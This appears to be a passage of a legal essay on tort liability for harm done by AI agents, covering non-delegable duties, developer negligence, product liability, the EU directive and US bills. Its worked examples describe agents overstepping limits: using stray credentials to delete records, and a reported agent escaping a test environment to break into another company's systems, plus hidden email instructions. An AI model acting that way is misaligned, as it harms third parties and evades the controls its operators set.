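The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement applies non-delegable duties to AI. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce added this discussion after consultation because its draft had covered only vicarious liability. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the statement's main example. An NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, obtains an AI diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it in treating patients, one of whom is harmed by a defect in the tool. The trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect is the developer's fault, although it may be able to recover some of what it pays from the developer.

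This conclusion depends on treating the developer as someone to whom the trust has delegated part of the patient's care. A buyer does not usually delegate anything to a manufacturer. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a metal tool splintered and injured an employee's eye because its makers had hardened it badly. The employer owed a non-delegable duty to take care over its employees' equipment, but the House of Lords held that it was not liable because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have discovered the flaw.

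Parliament reversed that result for employees in the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969. If defective equipment injures an employee and the defect is a third party's fault, the employer is liable as though it had been negligent, even if nobody can identify the third party. Not having to identify the third party would be useful in a long AI supply chain, but the Act does not cover patients.

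A court could avoid applying *Davie* by looking at how much of the treatment the tool performed. Software that a radiologist uses to enlarge and sharpen a scan is equipment. But if the software reads the scan instead of the radiologist, it performs part of the care the trust undertook to provide, and the company running it looks much more like the outside swimming business in *Woodland*.

### Why the supplier probably fails

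Suppose the accountancy firm was careful, but the developer had ignored tests in which the agent misused stray credentials. The supplier wants to hold the firm liable for the developer's carelessness.

Under English law the supplier's claim would probably fail on the first two features. The supplier is an independent business that looks after its own records, and it was never in the firm's care. The firm owed it at most a duty not to damage those records carelessly, which is much less than a positive duty to protect them. The fourth feature is also missing, because the firm delegated its own bookkeeping to the agent, not a task that it owed to the supplier.

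*Maloney* looks more promising because Maloney was also a stranger. But deleting invoices does not threaten death or serious injury, so section 423 would not apply. Section 424 applies only where a statute or regulation prescribes safeguards, and the example includes no equivalent of the Vehicle Code for bookkeeping agents.

### The same deletion in a hospital, a school and a factory

The result can change if the agent does the same thing to a different kind of record. Suppose a hospital trust's agent is reconciling pharmacy orders when an error blocks it. It uses a stray credential to delete the record of a patient's penicillin allergy, and a nurse then gives the patient penicillin. Keeping track of allergies is part of treating patients safely, so the trust would have to answer for a careless contractor that ran the system. It would probably also have to answer for a careless developer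 if the court followed the taskforce and not *Davie*.

Suppose a school hires a business to teach swimming, and the business's AI agent deletes the note that a pupil cannot swim. Supervising the pupil in the water is part of the school's own job, so the school would be liable if the business had set up its agent carelessly. The school would probably not be liable for similar carelessness by the bus company that drove the pupils to the pool, because schools do not normally hand control of the children to the driver.

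An employer owes its employees a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work. A factory would breach this duty if a contractor carelessly installed an agent, the agent deleted the entry showing that a technician was inside a machine, and someone then switched the machine on. The factory could not defend itself by saying that it lacked the expertise to manage the technology. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1938), Lord Macmillan said that an employer without the necessary technical knowledge must appoint someone who has it, but remains liable for that person's failures. Under the same case, the duty does not cover "casual" carelessness, such as an isolated departure from a sound system. The factory might argue that a single strange deletion falls within this exception, but the technician could reply that a system is unsound if software can delete such an entry.

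Even the supplier might succeed if it had given its records to the firm for safekeeping. In *Morris v C W Martin* (1966), a fur-cleaning company was liable when its employee stole a mink, although the owner had no contract with the company. But the law on looking after other people's property developed around physical goods, and a court might not extend it to a database.

### Recent Australian decisions

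Non-delegable duties have become more important in Australia because judges there have refused to widen vicarious liability. In *Bird v DP* (2024), the High Court of Australia confined vicarious liability to employers, which English judges have not done. An Australian claimant would therefore find it even harder than an English one to argue that an AI agent is like an employee.

On 11 February 2026, the High Court of Australia widened non-delegable duties in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church*. A priest had sexually abused a 13-year-old boy in 1969, after meeting him while teaching scripture at his school. A majority of the judges held that the priest's diocese had broken a non-delegable duty to the boy. They overturned the part of *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003) that had excluded intentional crimes from such duties.

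After *AA*, a defendant in Australia also cannot avoid a non-delegable duty just because its delegate acted deliberately. English judges had already reached that view in *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017). A deployer therefore could not escape such a duty by arguing that its agent appeared to act on purpose when it found a credential, chose a command and deleted a record.

Six of the seven judges in *AA* agreed that, for the duty to arise, the defendant must have undertaken the care, supervision or control of another's "person or property", or be in a position that gives it a particular responsibility for their safety. The reference to property would help a supplier that had entrusted its records to the firm, although one of the six, Justice Edelman, took property to mean "goods or land".

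Lawyers disagree about whether to call this liability strict. Foster (2026), in *Non-delegable duty and intentional torts*, describes the doctrine as a way of imposing strict liability for other people's wrongs. The law firm Lander & Rogers prefers "quasi-strict". Three of the judges said in a joint judgment that the liability was not absolute, because either the defendant or its delegate must have failed to take reasonable care. The liability is therefore strict in the sense that a defendant who took reasonable care can still be liable, but only if its delegate was careless.

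### Whose carelessness counts

When software did the work, it may be hard to find anyone who was careless. The Supreme Court of California dealt with a similar problem in *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968), decided the same day as *Maloney*. Bodo Dziabas's brakes failed because someone had soldered a hydraulic line badly and a shock absorber had rubbed against it. Nobody knew who had done the soldering or when. The court ordered a new trial at which Dziabas could try to prove that the defect was there before he bought the car, and that a reasonable inspection afterwards would not have found it. If he proved both, neither he nor the garages he had used would have been negligent, and he would not have broken his duty.

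Whoever soldered the line was presumably careless, but their carelessness would not count if Dziabas had not hired them. A deployer could make the same argument about the developer, which usually trains a model before the deployer licenses it. The argument is weaker if the developer still runs and updates the model during the contract, because any carelessness in doing so comes after the deployer has hired it.

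| Who fell short in the hospital example | Ordinary negligence claim against the trust | Claim for breach of a non-delegable duty |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's managers, in choosing or setting up the agent | Succeeds | Succeeds, but adds little |
| A contractor that ran the agent for the trust | Fails | Succeeds |
| The developer, in training the model | Fails | Succeeds if the developer counts as the trust's delegate |
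| Only the agent, whose work was worse than a competent person's | Fails | Unsettled |
| Nobody | Fails | Fails |

The fourth row may be the most important. According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. Patients may therefore often have no careless developer to hold liable, even when the agent's work was plainly bad.

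The patient has a better argument here than under vicarious liability, which fails because software cannot commit a tort. In an earlier case that Lord Sumption quoted with approval, Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a hospital could be liable for a staff member's negligent act even if that person owed the patient no separate duty. According to the joint judgment in *AA*, negligence is conduct and "not a state of mind". A judge could therefore compare the agent's work with a competent professional's, as Huberman proposes for vicarious liability.

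The trust would reply that judges have always had human delegates in mind. The joint judgment describes a delegate as "a person" who performs a function for the defendant, and in *Clark* no one argued that the hydraulic line itself was negligent. The dispute is then whether the agent is more like a delegate, such as the mechanic, or a piece of equipment, such as the hydraulic line.

For an agent that replaces a radiologist or pharmacist, the comparison with the mechanic seems better. The trust owes the patient careful treatment, and it should not be able to lower that standard by giving a professional's job to software. Accepting this would still be a new step for a court. It would also leave the last row of the table unchanged, because the patient has no claim if a competent radiologist would have missed the same tumour.

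Proof might be easier for the claimant than in an ordinary negligence case. Breaking the Vehicle Code created a presumption of negligence, so Dziabas had to prove that the people he had hired were careful. English patients normally have to prove negligence themselves, so they will need the trust's records. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service, advises organisations to record which AI tools and versions they are using at any time. Without the version, an expert might test a different model from the one that harmed the patient.

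### Agents with dangerous powers

Some agents can delete a company's backups, move large sums of money or control machinery. A court or legislature could impose a non-delegable duty on any business that gives an agent such powers, and could make the business owe that duty to strangers too.

The best precedent is probably *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), in which a fire spread from the authority's premises and destroyed goods another company had stored next door. The High Court of Australia held that someone who controls premises and brings in a dangerous substance or activity, or lets someone else do so, owes a non-delegable duty to people outside who have no control over it. The supplier could argue that the firm's network is like those premises and the agent's access is like the fire risk. The comparison is imaginative, but it fits the supplier's position well.

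Outsourcing provides another argument for the duty. Lord Sumption pointed out that schools once employed most of the people whose work they now buy in, and were vicariously liable for them, so recognising a non-delegable duty did not greatly increase schools' liability in the long run. Similarly, if the accountancy firm replaced a human bookkeeper with an agent, the supplier could no longer sue it for an employee's carelessness. But the firm would also shed that liability if it hired an outside bookkeeping company instead, and the law generally allows this.

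Traynor's practical reasons only partly apply to a deployer. The firm benefits from the agent and can insure against its mistakes. But it may be much less able than a car owner to choose a supplier that will promise to cover its losses, because a small firm often has to accept a software company's standard terms.

The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected in 1956 that contractors are often far richer than the people who hire them, so claimants do not need someone else to sue. Lady Hale answered in *Woodland* that large organisations now outsource work to much poorer, underinsured contractors. Both can be right about AI, because a leading developer is far richer than a small accountancy firm, but the application builder between them may be unable to pay a judgment.

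The main objection is that judges regard non-delegable duties as exceptional. Lord Sumption said that the difficulty was to stop the exception "from eating up the rule", because most of negligence law depends on fault. He added that the degree of risk could not determine whether a duty was non-delegable, since ordinary negligence already requires more care when an activity is riskier. That objection would apply directly to a duty that depends on how dangerous an AI agent's powers are.

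Older English cases make hirers liable for especially hazardous work, but Lord Sumption thought many of them rested on arbitrary distinctions. In *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik* (2008), the Court of Appeal confined the principle to activities that are exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. An AI agent will rarely meet that test, because a deployer can usually make it much safer by narrowing its permissions. The joint judgment in *AA* also requires an existing relationship in which the defendant has assumed responsibility for a vulnerable claimant. Judges in either country are therefore unlikely on their own to create such a duty towards strangers.

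Legislators could create a non-delegable duty for deployers more easily than courts could. A New South Wales statute already imposes such a duty on people who carry out building work, and it covers the financial losses of later owners. In *Pafburn v The Owners – Strata Plan No 84674* (2024), the High Court held that a property developer and a builder could not reduce their liability under that statute by blaming subcontractors. A statute on AI agents could list dangerous powers, require safeguards such as human approval for irreversible deletions, and make the deployer liable if anyone it relied on built those safeguards carelessly.

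Such a statute would help the supplier recover from a careful accountancy firm if the model's developer had been careless. If the developer had been careful too, the supplier would still bear the $1,000,000 loss. To show that the developer had been careless, the supplier would need evidence about the model's training and testing, most of which only the developer has.

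## Claims against the developer

The supplier may prefer to sue the developer because the developer trained the model, could have changed it, and is more likely than a small accountancy firm to have $1,000,000. The supplier can argue that the developer was careless, that the agent was a defective product, or that the developer should pay even if it was careful.

Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, according to Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

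### Carelessness in design, testing and release

The developer cannot avoid liability just because it had never heard of the supplier. That defence failed in Britain in *Donoghue v Stevenson*. New York's highest court had already rejected it in *MacPherson v Buick* (1916), where a car's wooden wheel collapsed and the maker was held liable to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. A company that sells agents for office work can foresee that they will handle other people's records.

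The supplier could criticise the model's design if the developer did not train it to leave other people's credentials alone or build in a pause before irreversible deletions. It could criticise the testing if the developer never tried the agent on a task in which an error blocked the work and a stray credential was within reach. The decision to release the agent would be hard to defend if the developer saw it misuse the credential in 60 of 2,000 tests and then sold it unchanged, without telling anyone. A developer that never ran the test would reply that nobody can test everything, but that reply became weaker after the widely reported PocketOS deletion in April 2026.

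Under Judge Hand's comparison of costs, a developer must do much more than a deployer. In the invented figures used earlier, each careful firm costs suppliers an average of $200 a year, so it need not spend more than that on further precautions. Across 100,000 such firms, the loss is $20 million a year. If the developer could halve that loss by retraining the model, it would be careless not to do so unless retraining cost more than $10 million a year. That cost must include any usefulness the agent loses, since an agent that refuses every unfamiliar credential will refuse some that its user wanted it to use.

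Causation is harder to prove, because training usually reduces a tendency without removing it. If better training would have lowered the rate of misuse from 3% to 1%, two out of three misuses would not have happened. There is then a 67% chance that better training would have prevented this deletion, so the supplier has shown that carelessness more likely than not caused its loss. If better training would have lowered the rate only to 2%, the chance is 33% and the supplier loses, even though the developer was just as careless. Judges do not always accept statistical arguments like this. The supplier has a stronger case if it can point to a built-in limit that would have stopped every deletion of this kind.

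### A duty borrowed from criminal law

The worked case has so far assumed that the supplier can recover for deleted records. If a court treated the loss as purely financial, the developer would probably owe the supplier no duty. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender who relied on it lost money. Judge Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants.

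Ramakrishnan thinks this rule leaves a "remedial black hole" for AI agents. He imagines a user who tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, which the agent does by defrauding someone. Even if the developer was careless, the victim has no claim against it in negligence. He compares the developer with a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot says clever-sounding things about the markets. Nobody thinks the trader should pay a person who invests on the parrot's advice, but the present rule gives the developer of a fraudulent agent the same protection.

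A general duty not to cause financial loss would be far too wide. Even a general duty not to enable fraud would expose a programming teacher to lawsuits over a pupil who later stole money online. Ramakrishnan instead proposes requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. This would help the supplier, because a human bookkeeper who used a stray password to wipe another company's records would commit a computer crime in both England and the United States.

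One of Ramakrishnan's arguments for the new duty is that leading developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, so they should not be able to deny responsibility for it. This stretches the law, because a claimant must usually have relied on a promise to hold someone to it, and the supplier had probably never heard of these promises. Ramakrishnan accepts this and answers that governments relied on them when they held back from regulating.

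His other main argument is better. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who committed the fraud, although the loss was purely financial. The bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. A developer with bad test results has similar knowledge, and it made the agent, whereas the bank had only hired its employee.

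### Inferring carelessness from what the agent did

Judges sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The passer-by did not have to show how it fell. Lawyers call this inference res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936), a man developed severe dermatitis from chemicals left in his woollen underwear. The manufacturer proved that it had a good washing process and had sold millions of garments without complaint. The Privy Council still inferred that someone in the factory had been careless.

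Ramakrishnan wants American courts to create a similar rule for AI models. If a model clearly malfunctioned, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could decide for either side. A stricter version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. Deleting the supplier's records meets both definitions.

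He thinks victims of really bad behaviour could probably find evidence of carelessness anyway, but that the cost of finding it might deter them from suing or push them into cheap settlements. They may also struggle to find expert witnesses, because many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

The inference of carelessness is weaker for a model than for a flour barrel. Barrels seldom fall out of windows unless someone is careless, but AI models misbehave even when their developers are careful by current standards. A better reason for the rule is that the developer, unlike the supplier, has the training and testing records. If the developer was careful, it can use those records to show that it was.

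The supplier would also have to rule out other companies as the cause. In *Evans v Triplex Safety Glass* (1936), a windscreen shattered about a year after its owner bought the car. The judge would not infer that the glass maker had been careless, because whoever fitted the windscreen might have strained it. The developer could similarly blame the application builder, especially if the builder had told the agent to clear errors by any means it could find. Older American versions of the rule require the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which no developer has once a deployer configures the agent. Ramakrishnan prefers the newer version, which requires that accidents of this type usually result from carelessness by companies like the defendant.

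### Whether software is a product

Under product liability, the supplier would not have to prove carelessness, but it would first have to persuade a court that the agent is a product. Judges have long distinguished things from information. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a book about mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. An American appeal court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished the book from charts for pilots, which it compared to a compass. An agent that deletes records is more like the compass than the book, because it harms the supplier by acting, not by giving information.

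No American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product, according to Ramakrishnan. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and a federal trial judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeal court is unlikely to review that ruling.

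Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) lists product liability among the tools that the taskforce thinks English law already has for dealing with AI harms. Product liability is not much use to the supplier, however. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), Sir Iain Glidewell thought that a disk carrying a program counted as goods but the program alone did not, which would make liability depend on how the software was delivered. The supplier's claim would fail in any case, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not cover damage to business property.

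Even where software is a product, product liability mostly applies to things that companies sell or distribute commercially. Ramakrishnan points out that it would not cover harm from a developer's internal use of a model, a stolen model, or many of the models released for anyone to download. He supports product liability only hesitantly, as an addition to negligence.

### What a defect is when nobody wrote the full design

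American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. The accountancy firm's agent doesn't fit this definition, because every copy of the model has the same weights. The supplier could argue that the developer never intended the agent to misuse credentials, but by that reasoning every disappointing result of training would be a manufacturing defect.

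Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and omitting it makes the product unreasonably dangerous. As the alternative, the supplier could propose a pause before irreversible deletions, or point to a rival agent that misused credentials in only 0.5% of the same tests. It does not have to say which weights the developer should have changed. In California, *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978) makes these claims easier. Once claimants show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

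The remaining kind is inadequate warning. A warning to the accountancy firm does little for the supplier, which never sees it. A developer that could have built a safer agent at a reasonable cost also should not be able to escape liability for a bad design by describing it in a manual.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles the dispute over whether software is a product by defining it as one. This includes AI systems, whether the customer downloads them or uses them over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Each member state has to pass national laws to implement it.

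A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider any ability of the product to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Under that approach, it would not help the developer to say that it never specified the deletion.

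Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that can still update its model therefore remains responsible for it long after the sale. Another company that substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. An accountancy firm that only gives its agent tasks and permissions has probably not substantially modified it.

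Control here means the ability to change the software, whether or not the developer can predict what it will do. This makes the directive well suited to AI agents, because a developer cannot avoid liability by showing that it did not expect its model's behaviour. The developer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove it. That defence would be hard to use for stray credentials now that the problem is well known.

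Claimants also get help with evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, unless the developer proves otherwise. These rules are close to the more aggressive version of Ramakrishnan's proposal.

The supplier still cannot claim under the directive, which compensates only human beings and excludes data used for professional purposes. If the agent had wiped a private customer's family photographs instead of a company's records, the customer could claim. Many victims of a business's AI agent will be other businesses, which have to rely on ordinary national tort law.

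### Four American proposals

American judges could impose strict liability on developers only by treating their work as abnormally dangerous, and a bookkeeping agent is too ordinary for that. Stricter rules would therefore mostly have to come from legislators. As of early December 2026, none of the four leading proposals is law, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that the present Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027.

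The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking an express promise about the product. A developer would also be strictly liable if the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The bill defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" and harm to include financial injury, which would remove two of the main difficulties in claiming against a developer.

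The bill does not explain what makes a product defective under its strict liability rule. For a claim about careless design, the supplier would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, and a court could infer a defect from the circumstances of the accident. If judges applied the same reasonable-alternative test to strict liability, the strict rule would add little for a supplier whose complaint is about design.

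Under the proposed *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place. The careful accountancy firm would therefore bear the risk of its developer going bankrupt. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, the rules would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier.

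The bill also seems inconsistent about whether businesses can sue. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and it defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation. But the section that creates the right to sue mentions only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. If the supplier is a company, it might have to ask an attorney general to sue.

The AI Agent Accountability Act is narrower. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced it around 1 October 2026, and that it would make agent operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent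 would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

This bill fits the facts of the worked case well, because the agent used a credential nobody had authorised it to use. The careful accountancy firm would not be liable, since it knew of no such danger. The developer's liability would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, a test close to negligence. The supplier might still have trouble suing, because the existing statute bars private claims over negligent software design. The supplier would benefit only if the amendment overrode that bar.

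US Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. It is the only one of the four proposals clearly meant to help a stranger harmed by an agent whose developer and deployer were both careful.

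The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill from a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It would make developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophes, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer could not use as a defense that its model acted on its own, and deployers would be exempt.

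The bill treats the development of advanced AI as extremely hazardous only when it causes a catastrophe, which is odd because the law normally decides whether an activity is hazardous before anyone knows the outcome. The threshold for computing power may also become outdated quickly as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. The supplier's loss is far too small to qualify on its own. The institute would add up harm over any 12-month period, but reaching $1 billion would take 1,000 similar deletions, which on the earlier figures would require five million careful firms. A court would also have to accept that deleted records are property damage.

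| Proposal | Who could be liable | For what | Is reasonable care a defence for the developer? | Could the supplier recover if everyone was careful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and the deployer in limited cases | Harm from AI products, including financial loss | Yes for design and warnings, no for a defective product | Possibly, if the agent was defective and companies can sue |
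| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Hacking by agents | In effect, yes | No |
| Draft CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by agents to third parties | No | Probably |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm | No | No, because the loss is too small |

### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration wants lawsuits to keep AI companies careful, but it has not backed a new rule for deciding them. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. President Trump has said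 the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but specified no penalty.

The rule Bessent described is not yet American law. At present, the creators of an AI agent are liable if they were careless, and perhaps if the agent was a defective product. Trahan's draft is closer to Bessent's statement than the law he wants to rely on is. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says that Hawley's call for new rules, including liability for developers, put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

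Stanciuc also reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. The careful version of the worked case shows how this could happen. A human who deleted the supplier's records could go to prison. But neither the firm nor the developer intended the deletion, so neither has committed the crime, and if both were careful, neither has been negligent. Every lawsuit over the deletion would then fail, so the prospect of being sued would not encourage anyone to prevent it.

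### Whether more autonomy should mean more liability for the developer

Some writers would move liability towards the developer as agents become more independent. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels, based on how wide the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. Responsibility begins to shift towards the developer at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with very little human involvement, and most of the liability falls on the developer's side, which includes the companies that build the software around the model. The developer and these companies would often be jointly responsible, so that the victim need not work out which of them was at fault.

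The scheme can also help decide when strict liability is justified. Agents at levels 1 to 3 are probably not dangerous enough to justify it. Level 4 agents might be, unless they have good built-in checks, such as requiring approval for transactions. Level 5 agents may be dangerous enough because people have so few chances to intervene.

The accountancy firm's agent falls in the middle. The firm decides when it works and gives it a goal, and the agent decides how to reach that goal with a few connected tools. Interface is least clear about agents like this. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at level 3, but a later passage leaves users in charge up to that level. The firm could also change the agent's level by turning off a confirmation prompt or connecting the agent to the whole office network. A developer would reasonably object if its liability increased because its customer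 had removed a safeguard.

Interface also warns that if less control always meant less liability, users might carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents, believing that someone else would pay. It therefore argues that users should remain responsible for choosing and overseeing their agents. Britain's rules for self-driving cars can protect the person in the driving seat more fully because the authorities must approve a car before it drives itself on the road, whereas nobody gives an accountancy firm a similar assurance about its agent.

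The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reaches a similar view by applying existing law. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce's reasoning means a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do on its own. Much would depend on the system's abilities and limitations, and on how closely someone supervised it or should have supervised it.

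The taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose models will usually escape liability for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. This is compatible with the previous view, despite appearances, because both depend on what the developer could have foreseen. In Legal IT Insider's account, the protection mainly concerns unforeseeable uses of a model, and application developers may owe a duty if they know how customers will use their product. The accountancy firm used the bookkeeping agent as everyone expected, but the agent behaved unexpectedly, and the developer was better placed than anyone to discover that behaviour through testing.

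The developer has a stronger defence if an attacker caused the deletion by hiding instructions in an email. Pinsent Masons report that the taskforce would rarely hold a developer or deployer liable for a bad actor's misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant could and should have prevented it. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for liability. The supplier could reply that such attacks are well known and that the developer should have trained the model to resist them.

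### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

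Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's rights or safety. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of unfair competition and seeks civil penalties. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

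*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the agents in the case as experimental. OpenAI trained the model, chose the task, set up the test environment and ran the agents itself, so it was both developer and deployer. The court will therefore not have to divide liability between a company that built an agent and another that used it. The state is also not seeking damages for a victim like the supplier. The lawsuit could still help later claimants if it reveals internal documents about what OpenAI knew from its tests, because a supplier suing a developer would need the same kind of evidence.

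## Dividing the loss between developer and deployer

Suppose the supplier wins against both companies. The accountancy firm gave its agent access to the whole office network, and the developer sold the model after seeing it misuse stray credentials in tests. The court finds that the deletion would not have happened without both failures, and assigns 30% of the fault to the firm and 70% to the developer. The supplier lost $1,000,000 and cannot recover more than that in total from the two companies.

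Under several liability, each defendant owes only its share, so the supplier collects $300,000 from the firm and $700,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the whole amount, and the supplier can collect from either or both until it has $1,000,000. A defendant that has paid more than its share can then claim the excess from the other in a claim for contribution.

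If both companies can pay, the two rules divide the loss in the same way. Under joint and several liability, the supplier might collect everything from the firm, which is easier to find, and leave the firm to recover $700,000 from the developer. The firm would have to bring a second claim, but its final loss would still be $300,000.

The rules produce different results if the firm has only $100,000. Under several liability, the supplier collects that $100,000 from the firm and $700,000 from the developer, and bears the remaining $200,000 itself. Under joint and several liability, the developer has to pay $900,000. It can claim $200,000 of that from the firm, but the firm has no money left.

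The developer will object that it has to pay what its customer can't. The supplier can reply that someone has to bear the loss, and that the supplier was not at fault at all. The supplier has the better argument, because the developer profits from selling to small firms and could require them to carry insurance. The argument is weaker against a hospital that is 5% to blame and also has to pay a bankrupt software company's 95% share.

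Many American states have compromised by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault reaches a set threshold. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied how people divide blame for harm done by AI, put the usual threshold at 50% or 51%. The table shows what the supplier would collect if the firm could pay only $100,000.

| Rule | Developer 70% at fault | Developer 50% at fault |
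|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint liability only at 51% or more | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |

Under the threshold rule, moving the developer from 50% to 51% would be worth $400,000 to the supplier. Nobody can measure fault that precisely.

The supplier's own carelessness can also reduce or eliminate the damages it recovers. Most American states and England use comparative fault, which reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault. Some states bar recovery if that share reaches 50% or 51%, and Maryland is one of the few that bar it if the claimant has any fault.

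Suppose that the supplier was 20% at fault for emailing its credential, the firm 24% and the developer 56%. The supplier is then entitled to $800,000. If the firm can pay only $100,000 of its $240,000 share, the supplier receives $660,000 under several liability and $800,000 under joint and several liability. Some states instead divide the unpaid $140,000 between the supplier and the developer in proportion to their fault, so the supplier receives about $763,000. This last rule seems the fairest of the three when the claimant was partly to blame.

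### The Contribution Act in England

English judges generally apply joint and several liability when two companies' wrongs cause the same indivisible loss. The accountancy firm might therefore have to pay the full $1,000,000 and then claim against the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

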